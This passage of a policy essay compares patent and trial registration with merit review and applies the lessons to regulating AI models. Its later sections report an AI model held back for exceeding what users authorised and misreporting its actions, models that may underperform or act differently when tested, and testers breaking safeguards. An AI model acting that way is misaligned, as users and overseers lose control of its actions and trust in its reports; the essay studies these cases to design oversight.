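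*c* > *p* × *d* + *b* × *h*

If an examiner would have stopped 200 of the 1,000 applications, waiting costs $5 million plus 200 times the average harm from a bad patent. Waiting is then more expensive than examination if that average exceeds $25,000. The formula still favors examination, because it assumes that no examined patent ever goes to court.

Lemley estimated that if examiners worked for 36 hours on each application, the extra cost would be $1.52 billion a year, including applicants' legal fees. He assumed that the office would then issue 10% fewer patents, which would save 10% of the $2.62 billion that companies spent on patent lawsuits and licensing, or $262 million. Even if the extra time eliminated every patent that a court would have struck down, the saving would be only $1.21 billion.

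He also considered companies that pay for a licence to a bad patent because a lawsuit would cost more. His high estimate of the avoidable cost was $443 million a year. Adding that to the $262 million gives $705 million, still less than half the cost of the extra examination.

But Lemley did not recommend registration. He noted that courts ruled on a patent's validity an average of 8.6 years after it was issued, and that examiners make applicants narrow claims that would otherwise cover a whole industry. He preferred a compromise modelled on Japan's system, in which the office would register every invention but examine it only if the owner asked. Owners who wanted to enforce their patents would have to request examination. Examiners could then spend much longer on the few patents that mattered.

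He also wanted American courts to defer less to patent examiners. A challenger had to prove a patent invalid by "clear and convincing evidence", even when relying on evidence the examiner had never seen. A quick review can miss problems, and strong legal protection then makes them harder to correct in court. An AI law would repeat this mistake if it protected developers from lawsuits because an official had spent a few days reviewing their model.

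### Kieff's case for registering patents

Scott Kieff, also a law professor, took the argument further in *The Case for Registering Patents* (2003). He described a system in which the patent office would put applications online without examining them, much as the SEC does with companies' filings. The office might charge about $1,000 to discourage junk applications. Courts would no longer give patents special protection, or would at least make them easier to challenge.

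Lemley's argument depends on how few patents matter. Kieff adds that even for a single patent, a lawsuit may be a cheaper way than examination to find out whether it is valid. The best evidence against a patent is often an old product or an obscure manual. An examiner may never find it, but a competitor may have it in a filing cabinet, and has a strong reason to produce it if the patent's owner sues them.

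Amazon's patent on one-click buying shows how this works and what it costs. In December 1999 Amazon won a court order that forced the bookseller Barnes & Noble to add a second click to its website. An appeals court cancelled the order in 2001 because it found serious doubts about the patent's validity. Kieff roughly estimates that Barnes & Noble had spent over $2 million on lawyers by then. The companies settled, and the patent ran for its full term without any court deciding whether it was valid.

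Barnes & Noble had plenty of money and a good case, but it still didn't settle the question for everyone else. It wanted to run its website, and once it had a licence, it had no reason to keep paying lawyers to help other shops. Kieff accepted that the choice between the two systems would depend on data he didn't have, and presented registration as a model for thinking about reform.

### What happens when examiners have less time

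Some of the missing data came from promotions inside the patent office. The University of Illinois News Bureau reports that each promotion cut the time an examiner got per application by 10% to 15%, until the most senior examiners had about half as long as junior ones.

Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman (2014) used these cuts to measure how review time affects examiners' decisions. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, they compared decisions before and after promotion, using 1.4 million applications from 2002 to 2012. After a promotion, an examiner searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents. Experience can't easily explain this, because it grows gradually while the time allowance drops on a particular day. Senior examiners didn't simply receive better inventions either, because the office assigns applications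 within each technical group largely at random.

Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, later redid Lemley's calculation. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, they found that doubling examiners' time would cost $660 million a year and save more than $900 million. Lemley had expected longer examinations to increase applicants' legal bills, but Frakes and Wasserman found savings in the application process as well as in court. Their figures deserve more weight because they are based on what examiners did when their time changed.

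Besides giving examiners more time, a patent office could improve examination by limiting repeated attempts. Lemley complained that examiners could never permanently reject an American patent application, because the applicant could always file it again. Examiners earned credit for finishing cases, and the surest way to finish one was to grant the patent. *Screening Property Rights for Innovation*, a later economic study, estimates that limiting the rounds of negotiation would make examination faster and better. An AI regulator could face the same pressure to approve if Larch, the imaginary developer, kept resubmitting a weak safety case for Larch 3. The regulator could charge Larch a fee and require new evidence for each new attempt.

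### Why courts miss most bad patents

Doubling examiners' time is a much smaller change than abolishing their jobs. One study models pure registration and finds it worse than either the current system or no patents at all.

Schankerman and Schuett (2020), in *Patent Screening, Innovation, and Welfare*, treat a patent as worth granting only if nobody would have developed the invention without one. Otherwise customers pay a higher price for something they would have got anyway. Using a model fitted to American data and revised in 2021, they estimate that 60% of applications are for unnecessary patents. Examiners stop a little under half of those, so about 44% of the patents they grant are unnecessary.

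Removing examination from the model cut the office's costs by about 65%, but it raised the loss to society from high prices, before any court challenges, by 74%. The net benefit from innovation fell by 5.2%, even though the courts in the model never make a mistake.

The courts can't do much about unnecessary patents because they hardly ever see them. Under the current system, only 17% of these patents are valuable enough for a competitor to consider challenging. In about two-thirds of those cases, the owner avoids a challenge by offering the competitor a good deal, which leaves only around 6% of unnecessary patents at real risk.

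Suppose it would cost a competitor $1 million to challenge a patent on a better hinge. The patent owner could pay the competitor a lump sum to accept a royalty on every hinge. The royalty would keep hinge prices high, and the two companies could share the profit. Customers would lose money, but they have no part in the negotiations and probably don't know about the patent.

The exact size of the loss is uncertain. Schankerman and Schuett put it at 6.7% in a summary published in November 2020, before they revised the model. Examiners also don't assess whether an invention would have appeared anyway, and the model assumes that the legal tests they apply are a good substitute for that question. But the reason courts miss bad patents doesn't depend on the exact figures. A system that waits for disputes works only if someone harmed by a bad patent has enough money at stake to start one.

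In the model, the current level of examination is too low. Doubling the office's budget for each application would increase the net benefit from innovation by 1.5%, and the best policy found would increase it by 3%. Under that policy, examiners would catch 82% of unnecessary applications, and applicants would pay about five times as much as they do now.

Patent examiners couldn't find everything even with a generous budget. *The Complicated Relationship of Patent Examination and Invalidation* (2020) argues that some questions about a patent are unsuitable for examination in advance, so a later challenge may be the first time anyone considers them. A shop might have sold the patented device years earlier, with no record in any database. AI reviewers will have the same difficulty with dangers that appear only when thousands of people use a model, so approval shouldn't prevent later investigation.

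### Australia's two-step patent

Australia tried something close to Lemley's compromise. From 2001 an inventor could get an *innovation patent* after a formalities check. It lasted up to eight years, but the owner couldn't enforce it until an examiner had certified it. Competitors could request an examination too.

A Melbourne lawyer, John Keogh, tested the new system in its first year by applying for a patent on the wheel, which he called a "circular transportation facilitation device". The office granted it, but Keogh couldn't have made anyone pay for using a wheel, because the patent would never have survived an examination. In Ruggles's day, a swindler with such a patent could have demanded money immediately.

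The Australian rule dealt with that problem well. It also avoided many examinations, since most owners never asked for one. A 2015 study by economists at the Australian patent office found that roughly four in five of the small firms and private inventors who used the system never obtained an enforceable right, and most let their patents lapse early.

Those figures can support either side. Lemley would say the office sensibly avoided examining patents nobody needed. The Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, concluded in 2016 that the system did little for the small businesses it was meant to help, and recommended abolishing it. Small firms had paid for patents that were of little use to them, and competitors couldn't tell which uncertified patents might survive examination. Larger companies also used the system tactically. A company with an ordinary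 application pending could see a rival's product, file an innovation patent written to cover it, and have it certified quickly.

Australia closed the system to new applications in August 2021, and the last innovation patents will expire by August 2029. The closure is weak evidence against examining patents only when owners want to enforce them, because examiners also had to apply a lower standard. An ordinary patent needs an *inventive step*, meaning the invention can't be obvious to an expert. For an innovation patent, the invention only had to differ from existing technology in a way that contributed substantially to how it worked, even if the difference was obvious. Some patents that passed full examination were therefore still trivial, and a stricter standard might have fixed that without examining every patent.

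### What the DABUS patent decided

In July 2021, South Africa granted a food container patent that named an AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. Stephen Thaler, the American computer scientist who built DABUS, had filed similar applications around the world. News outlets announced that South Africa had recognised the first AI inventor.

South Africa's patent office checks an application's form but not whether the invention is new, so its decision to grant the patent meant only that the papers were acceptable. It didn't establish that the container was new, that Thaler was entitled to the patent or that South African law allows a machine to be an inventor. A court could still rule on all three if somebody applied to cancel the patent.

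The British, European and American offices refused Thaler's applications because their laws required a human inventor and the forms didn't name one, not because their examiners judged the container more strictly. The applications failed a formalities check. A clerk can enforce an important rule if the law turns it into a question with a clear answer on the form. A law could likewise tell an AI registrar to reject any filing that doesn't name a person responsible for shutting the model down, and the registrar could apply it without knowing anything about AI.

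South Africa's cabinet had already approved a policy in 2018 to introduce full examination gradually, and the patent office began training examiners. Three years later the office was still granting patents without examining them, so the policy made no difference to Thaler. Training enough examiners takes time, and a country that starts with a register because it lacks experts may keep it for much longer than it planned.

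### Why AI models are a harder case for waiting

The argument for waiting is strongest where there are many filings, few of them matter, and a bad one does little harm before somebody challenges it. Lemley was writing about 275,000 patent applications a year. There are only about five frontier AI labs, and most of the models they release will have many users, so reviewers would spend little time on models that nobody uses.

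The harm also comes at a different point. A bad patent does much of its damage when the owner comes forward to demand money. The other side then knows whom to fight and can ask a court to cancel the patent. If a criminal uses Larch 3 to make a chemical weapon, the victims get no warning, so they can't dispute Larch's claims about its safeguards in time.

The same formula can roughly estimate when review is worthwhile. Suppose a thorough review costs $10 million per model, and one model in 100 has a flaw that the review would catch and the developer would otherwise miss. If we ignore the cost of later disputes, review pays for itself when such a flaw would do more than $1 billion of damage on average. If only one model in 1,000 has such a flaw, the average damage would need to exceed $10 billion. Nobody knows the real share, and a review that misses the flaw would not prevent any of the damage.

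Lemley's compromise may still be useful for AI if the examination comes early enough. In Australia, the owner of an innovation patent needed a certificate before enforcing it, and enforcement was when the patent could start to do serious harm. The equivalent for an AI model is to require examination before the developer releases it or lets it work as an agent inside the company. Developers could register experimental models without a full review and discard most of them, leaving reviewers more time for the few that developers want to deploy.

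## What a public listing changes, and when it is mistaken for approval

A public register can change behavior even if officials never judge the entries, because outsiders can compare what people promised with what they did. The best evidence comes from ClinicalTrials.gov, a US government register of medical research opened in 2000, where researchers describe a trial's design and name the main result they plan to measure. The site doesn't vet the studies it lists, and some clinics have used their listings to make unproven treatments look official.

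### Heart trials before and after registration

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all supported by the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with two of the 25 later trials (8%). All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had been registered before publication.

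Registration could cause such a drop by stopping researchers from choosing their main measure after seeing the results. Under the usual statistical test, a useless drug has about a one in 40 chance of looking beneficial on any one measure. If researchers track 20 unrelated measures, the chance that at least one looks good is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Measures of heart disease tend to move together, so the real chance would be lower, but researchers would still have many chances to find a favorable result. Once they have publicly named their main measure, readers can notice if they switch to another.

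In 12 of the 25 registered trials, the treatment showed a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to present those benefits as their main results, about half of the later trials might have reported success, not far below the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin accept that a before-and-after comparison can't prove that registration caused the change. Ordinary heart care improved over the period, which left new treatments less room to help. The institute also became more involved in running its trials, and journals began to demand fuller reporting at about the same time. Tougher comparison treatments seem unlikely to explain the change, because researchers compared treatments with placebos about as often after 2000 as before it.

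The trials' start dates are another reason to think that the fall from 57% to 8% probably exaggerates the effect of registration, though registration may well have made researchers more honest. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, so their researchers could only have registered them partway through. Two of those 18 published in 2000, within months of the register's opening. Many of the researchers had probably chosen a main measure in private years earlier, and registering it would have changed little.

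AI developers could register their safety tests in the same way. Larch, the imaginary developer, might run 20 tests on Larch 3 and publish only the 12 that went well. If Larch had to register the tests and pass marks beforehand, anyone could ask what happened to the other eight. The registrar wouldn't need to judge whether the tests were any good, but someone else would have to.

### Missing results and missing fines

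Many researchers must also post their results. A 2007 law gives them a year from the last measurement of the main outcome, but people disputed which trials it covered until a detailed rule took effect in 2017. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked all 4,209 trials they could identify with results due under the rule by September 2019. Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 (41%) and had posted nothing for 1,523 (36%).

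The federal government had the worst record of any kind of sponsor, reporting 31% of its own trials on time. Companies did better than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, and organisations with many trials did far better than those with few. This suggests that many late sponsors lacked staff and routines, and that not all of them were hiding bad results. The frontier AI labs are large companies, so they may do better at filing on time. But companies in the study that missed a deadline were more likely than other late sponsors to leave the results unreported.

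Results missing from a register may still be public elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Only 46% had results in the register, but within five years 81% had reported them somewhere, usually in a journal. Researchers had registered just 64% of the trials in advance. For the rest, nobody can use the register to tell whether the main measure changed during the trial.

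The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 for each day that results are late. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the agency could have collected over $4 billion by September 2019, but they knew of no fines. An FDA analyst had told them that the agency's goal was "voluntary compliance". A campaign group, Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, later petitioned the agency to send at least 250 preliminary warnings a year and to fine sponsors who ignored formal notices, according to the agency's reply (FDA 2024). Pink Sheet's *Clinical Trial Reporting* says the agency agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but cited its discretion in refusing to impose the fines.

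By April 2026, according to Columbia Gorge News, the FDA had sent 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, and none had led to a fine. The table of formal notices on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page lists no penalties for the eight recipients. Instead of imposing penalties, the agency sent reminders on 30 March to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. An internal analysis had found no results for 29.6% of the trials that very probably had to report them (FDA, 2026). That is lower than the 36% in 2019, but the two studies chose their trials differently, so compliance may not have improved.

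New York's fine for an AI developer that fails to file will be less than a tenth of the FDA's daily maximum. If the state's new office is as reluctant to impose fines as the FDA has been, large developers that don't file will risk little more than embarrassment.

A register can embarrass those who break its rules only if it is public. DeVito and colleagues could count the trials with overdue results because anyone can download the data from ClinicalTrials.gov, and they built a website that names each overdue trial and its sponsor. Nobody outside government could do that with the mostly confidential AI register that McKernon and colleagues propose. But publicity wasn't enough to fix the problem. The share of trials that complied had stopped rising by July 2018, a few months after the first results were due.

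### Stem-cell clinics on a government website

Linda Smith, a Californian with worn cartilage in her knees, searched ClinicalTrials.gov for a study that might help her avoid surgery. She found one run by a clinic called StemGenex, which told her that taking part would cost $14,000. Smith, a retired hospital administrator, knew that most trials are free, and she refused.

KFF Health News' *Warning*, which tells her story, describes how the clinic advertised its place on the register. StemGenex said on its website that having registered studies gave it a "significant advantage compared with treatment centers offering unregistered studies", and that patients could now choose a treatment "that focuses on both safety and efficacy". The clinic denied charging for research, saying that patients paid for the treatment and could then volunteer for a separate study of how well it worked.

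In *ClinicalTrials.gov, stem cells and 'pay-to-participate' clinical studies*, bioethicist Turner (2017) found that many American businesses were recruiting customers through ClinicalTrials.gov listings. Turner identified seven studies that openly said patients would pay and 11 that charged them without saying so, according to *Pay-to-participate stem cell clinical trials, the ugly stepchild of ClinicalTrials.gov*, a post by CIRM, California's stem-cell research agency.

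The eighteen studies were a tiny share of the roughly 250,000 then on the site, but paid studies could make up a good part of the much shorter list a patient sees when searching for a stem-cell treatment for bad knees. Fung, Yuan and colleagues (2017), in *Responsible Translation of Stem Cell Research*, counted 48 registered trials by clinics known for selling stem-cell treatments to travelling patients, none of which had reported results. According to EuroStemCell's *U.S. Businesses using ClinicalTrials.gov to market unproven and unlicensed stem cell interventions*, some patients have sued over injuries they blame on unproven treatments, including treatments given in listed studies.

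Turner wants the site to check whether the FDA has allowed a study to go ahead, where the law requires its permission. A clerk could do this from the FDA's records without judging the treatment. The law would have to be clear about which studies need permission, and for stem cells it often wasn't. The site could also include a question about what participants pay. When KFF Health News raised this, an official called it "a valid question" but thought the site was unlikely to add it.

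### Certificates the FDA never issued

Some sellers of medical devices display "FDA registration certificates" beside their products to make registration seem more impressive. FDA explains on a page for consumers that it does not issue certificates to companies that register their factories. Other businesses produce them, often with the agency's logo. American rules treat this as *misbranding*, a form of illegal labelling, and forbid any claim that creates "an impression of official approval because of registration" (FindLaw's *Misbranding by reference to establishment registration or to registration number*).

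The certificates spread in 2020, when the pandemic brought a surge of masks and tests from new suppliers. In *China Office Sees Increase in Use of Misleading Medical Device Registration "Certificates"*, FDA officials Shaw-Dore, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) describe manufacturers passing the certificates to importers with the shipping papers. Professional buyers can be misled as well as patients. The officials add that some companies may not know what registration means. In March 2021 the FDA asked 25 issuers to stop, 16 in China and the rest in the United States.

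Goodwin's *Avoiding Misbranding* (2022), a law firm's review of FDA records, reports that the agency had sent 13 warning letters about misleading use of registration since 2017, 12 of them concerning pandemic masks or antibody tests. The FDA also sent four letters to companies over claims such as "FDA approved" for devices that had only 510(k) clearance, so companies can evidently blur the difference between two kinds of merit review too.

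The same register works well for identifying companies. A shipment can't enter the United States unless its registration and listing numbers are valid and match the product. FDA staff in China also contact newly registered factories every month to confirm where they are and what they make. These checks help officials trace a bad mask to its maker, but a nurse can't use them to judge whether the mask works.

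### How far a reader can misjudge the risk

Buyers who mistake a listing for approval can underestimate a model's risk. In a hypothetical group of 100 AI models, five are dangerous. A review catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly stops 10% of the safe ones. On average, it approves one dangerous model and 85.5 safe ones, so about 1.2% of approved models are dangerous. A registrar lists all 100, of which 5% are dangerous. A buyer who assumes the listed models have passed this kind of review therefore underestimates the risk about fourfold.

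In general, let *p* be the share of all models that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous models that the review catches, and *f* the share of safe models that it wrongly stops. The share of approved models that are dangerous is then

*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The buyer's mistake grows with the quality of the review that the buyer imagines. The table keeps the other figures the same.

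| Dangerous models the imagined review catches | Risk the buyer assumes | Actual risk among listed models | Risk understated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5% | 5% | 1.1 times |
| 80% | 1.2% | 5% | 4.3 times |
| 95% | 0.3% | 5% | 17 times |

Confusing a register with a review is most dangerous where a regulator has earned the public's trust. Buyers who think officials are incompetent lose little by making this mistake. That trust helps explain why device sellers want the FDA's logo on their certificates.

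The example also assumes that buyers come across all 100 models equally often. In practice, a company with no better evidence of safety has more reason to advertise its listing, as StemGenex did. If the makers of all five dangerous models but only 20 safe ones mention the register in their advertisements, one in five of the models advertised this way is dangerous, so a buyer who notices the claim should become more suspicious.

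### Warnings and bans

The warning on French patents, "without government guarantee", matched the law as written. Under an act of 1844, officials issued patents at the applicant's risk and did not guarantee the invention's reality, novelty or merit, as Galvez-Behar (2009) explains in *Les faux-semblants du droit de l'inventeur*.

The phrase *sans garantie du gouvernement* ("without government guarantee") was soon shortened to SGDG. This saved space on a product, but buyers had to know what the letters meant. The owner of an old drawing tool asked Guichet du Savoir, a French library service, about the "SGDG patent" that protected it, and the librarians spelled out the phrase in their reply. One enquiry can't show how buyers understood the letters a century earlier, but it is easy to see how buyers could have mistaken them for a mark of quality.

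The warning wasn't entirely accurate either, because officials quietly examined some inventions while telling the public that they examined none. French law didn't allow patents on medicines, so officials had to decide whether some inventions were medicines. In 1904 an expert committee considered a lotion for hair loss. The committee's secretary wrote that it didn't judge patents on their merits, but admitted in the same report to asking several specialists about one of the lotion's ingredients.

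ClinicalTrials.gov has carried a notice that a listing "does not reflect endorsement by the National Institutes of Health", which runs the site. Turner thinks the notice is plainly insufficient, since people use the site precisely because they trust it. The FDA has taken a similar view of the notices on registration certificates. In *Irvin Inc* (2021), a warning letter to a company that displayed such a certificate, the FDA objected that the notice was in small type and that readers could easily overlook it.

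These judgements come from a critic and a regulator, neither of whom tested what readers understood. An AI regulator could run such a test cheaply before opening its register. It could show an entry to several hundred business customers, include the notice for only half of them, and ask them all what they think officials have checked. If most of those who saw the notice still answer "safety", the regulator should rewrite the notice or redesign the entry.

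A company can also quote the listing in its own advertisement without the notice that appears on the government website. A ban on claiming approval applies wherever the seller makes the claim, and doesn't depend on customers reading the small print. The American ban on presenting registered shares as approved works this way, as does the device rule. But somebody has to enforce a ban, and 13 warning letters in about five years may have reached only a fraction of the sellers who broke the device rule. Legislators should use both methods, because a clear notice costs almost nothing and a ban lets officials act against companies that leave it out.

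### Lists of AI developers and models

New York must publish its list of large AI developers from 1 January 2027. The section that creates the list, as published by the New York State Senate, does not require a disclaimer or forbid developers from advertising their filings. Larch could truthfully write "registered with New York State's AI oversight office" on its sales page. A hospital choosing an AI model might assume the office had tested Larch 3, even though the filing only identifies the company and its owners.

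The list could also give large companies an advantage without anyone lying. A small developer doesn't have to file, so its name may be missing from a list that the hospital now treats as a minimum requirement. The hospital would then reject the developer because its revenue was too low to require filing, while believing the developer had failed some kind of check.

The European Commission puts a model on the EU's list of models with systemic risk mainly because the model is very capable. Some customers may take a listing as proof that officials have made the model safe, while others may avoid it as officially dangerous and choose an unlisted model that nobody has examined. The Commission should state beside each name that the model is listed mainly for its capability.

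New York's list hasn't begun, so the prediction that it will be misused rests on what happened with trials and devices. Legislators still have time to add a sentence like the one in the device rule, which forbids any claim that creates an impression of official approval because of a filing. They should also drop the logo that McKernon and colleagues propose, since it would give developers the kind of badge that device sellers had to forge.

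The oversight office could act sooner by printing what it has checked on the same line as each developer's name. Larch's entry might read "Filed 14 January 2027. Company details only. No model tested." Anyone who copied the entry would then copy the warning too, unless they deliberately deleted it. If New York's planned testing centre later examined Larch 3, the office would have to update the line, or it would repeat France's mistake of denying an examination that had taken place. The new line should name the version tested, the dangers covered and the result, because "tested by New York State" on its own could mislead a hospital even more than "registered".

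## Can a reviewer judge a powerful AI model on its merits?

If New York's planned centre tests Larch 3, the imaginary model from earlier sections, it will have to decide what counts as a pass. No regulator has a settled answer for frontier models. But in September 2026 OpenAI tested its own model GPT-6.1 Astra and held it back, so at least some judgements of this kind are possible.

### What the standard could be

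A *capability threshold* is the simplest standard. It bars developers from releasing a model that can do some dangerous thing, or lets them release it only with extra protection. The reviewer needs tests that get the best possible performance out of the model. One success proves that Larch 3 can break into a server. Proving that it can't is much harder, because a failure may only mean that the tester gave it poor tools or too little time.

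OpenAI sets thresholds for itself in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The same day, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework. The new version may well be stricter, and OpenAI also added monitoring that requires about 20% more computation. Still, if a threshold were set in law, developers would have to be unable to rewrite it when a model gets close to it.

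A law could instead require a safeguard that works to a stated level, which testers would measure by trying to break it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that its testers had got past the safeguards of every system they tried, but that the time they needed had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models. A useful rule would therefore set a minimum amount of expert effort needed to break a safeguard, and raise it as attackers improve. A rule that safeguards must never fail would have blocked every system the institute tested.

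The most flexible standard is a *safety case*, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Larch might argue that a criminal would need ten separate answers to make the chemical weapon, that its safeguards let through one dangerous request in 20, and that it closes any account after three blocked requests. If the outcomes of the requests are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers from one account is less than one in 100 billion.

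A good reviewer would challenge the word "independent", because someone who finds wording that gets past the safeguards once can probably use it nine more times, and can open a new account after each failure. The impressive number then means almost nothing. Larch would need evidence about how attackers behave and a reason to think it had listed all the serious dangers. *Certified Safe* says the regulator's list of requirements should be "demonstrable, specific, and comprehensive", and comprehensiveness is the hardest of these to establish.

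OpenAI has since proposed that all labs show they have adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed limits. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the company did not specify the threshold or how a developer would pass, so a regulator would have to define both.

### The model OpenAI shelved

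GPT-6.1 Astra was due to power ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product, Codex, in October. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within what users had authorised and the other on reporting what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

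An outside reviewer could probably have run both evaluations. Suppose a user asks a model to fix one file, and it changes five but reports changing only one. Software could detect both the scope failure and the reporting failure by comparing the instruction, the log of the model's actions and its report. The reviewer would need access to both models with the same tools, and enough tasks to tell a real difference from luck. If the old model overstepped in 2% of tasks and the new one in 4%, the reviewer would need about 1,100 tasks per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running that many would be a lot of work by hand but manageable with automated tests.

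An outsider would have found the decision harder to make. OpenAI could hold the model back on suspicion, without having to convince anyone else. A regulator would have had to explain why 4% was too many, perhaps to a judge, while OpenAI's lawyers pointed out that the more persistent model also finished more of its customers' work. Comparing the model with its predecessor helps only if the predecessor was acceptable. Device clearance has the same weakness.

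The case is also a poor guide to how companies behave under little scrutiny. OpenAI made its decision two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face and, as Beaumont notes, the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. A company under less pressure might have released the model with a warning. But OpenAI gave up an important product launch because of test results, which is evidence against the claim that AI testing is too primitive to support any refusal.

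### How well can anyone measure a model?

The best-known measure of what models can do is METR's *time horizon*. METR gives models and skilled people the same tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the people take. A model with a time horizon of five hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about one hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimated a horizon of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026. It also found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. The post's full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

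One reason is that few long tasks have been timed. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts the result for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law had required approval for any model above 20 hours, officials couldn't have told whether it applied to this one.

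The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons, however, could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another. METR may also have used stronger people to time the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested. A legislature can therefore use the trend to plan how often to revise a rule, but should be wary of writing a specific number of hours into it.

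The same proportional increase in time horizon can also reflect different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

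Performance on ordinary work looks much weaker. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared a benchmark-based estimate with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For an 80% success rate, the benchmarks implied a horizon of 26.7 hours in September, while the company data implied about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Some of the gap may come from staff giving the models tasks that nobody could do, which the essay discusses. Even so, a gap of more than a hundredfold is too large for a regulator to ignore.

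The relevant figure depends on the danger. Software can check immediately whether an attack has broken into a server, much as METR's software checks whether a task is finished, so benchmarks may predict hacking ability fairly well. Planning a long research project is more like the messy work in the company data. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and warned that it might not extend to other work.

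METR has started to include tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A regulator therefore can't yet rely on AI to write its tests. The best models have improved at this kind of work, though, moving from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Tasks that require judgement are slow and expensive to run because people have to grade them, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to stay hard to establish.

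A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so a good score doesn't guarantee good behaviour afterwards. Reviewers need information from inside the company to judge how far to trust a result. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how its reviewers used AI to read GPT-5's reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. Only the company could supply those answers, and a law could make false answers an offence.

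### What changes while officials wait

A doubling time of 3.6 months makes it possible to estimate how far the best models will advance during a review or a delay. If *t* is the wait in months, the time horizon grows by a factor of

2^(*t* / 3.6)

The table starts from 27 hours and assumes that the trend continues.

| Wait | Where the period comes from | Growth | A 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
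| 30 days | Longest federal voluntary review | 1.2 times | 33 hours |
| 45 days | Early access in the blocked Senate bill | 1.3 times | 36 hours |
| 90 days | American review of new chemicals | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| 180 days | FDA's limit for high-risk devices | 3.1 times | 84 hours |
| 18 months | Delay before most of the SAFE AI Act applies | 32 times | 864 hours |

The table shows how far the leading models would have advanced by the time officials decided. Larch 3 would stay the same unless Larch altered it. For the shorter reviews, that advance is smaller than the possible error in measuring the horizon, so cutting a review from 45 days to 30 would do little to keep its results up to date. Those 15 days would still matter a great deal to a developer because its rivals could be selling better models.

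The 18-month delay is much more serious. If this trend continues, the best models at the end of it would complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. A regulator that spent the delay building tests around today's models would probably find those tests too easy to be useful.

Harder tests also cost more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million. Twenty people would need four weeks, about the time it would take the horizon to grow from 27 hours to 32. At the same hourly rate, 50 tasks of 864 hours would cost about $27 million, almost twice the annual budget of CAISI, the federal testing office. Regulators will need cheaper methods, such as testing the difficult steps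 of a long task separately, although a model that manages each step might still fail to combine them.

None of these figures measures danger. The time horizon measures success at useful tasks, not whether a model would stay within its instructions or whether Larch's safeguards would hold, so a 32-fold increase doesn't make a model 32 times as likely to cause a disaster. GPT-6.1 Astra's problem was its conduct, and a longer time horizon could have made the model look like an improvement. Forecasts can also go wrong quickly. In January, before joining METR, Cotra's median guess for the time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and by March that already seemed much too low.

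### When the review should happen

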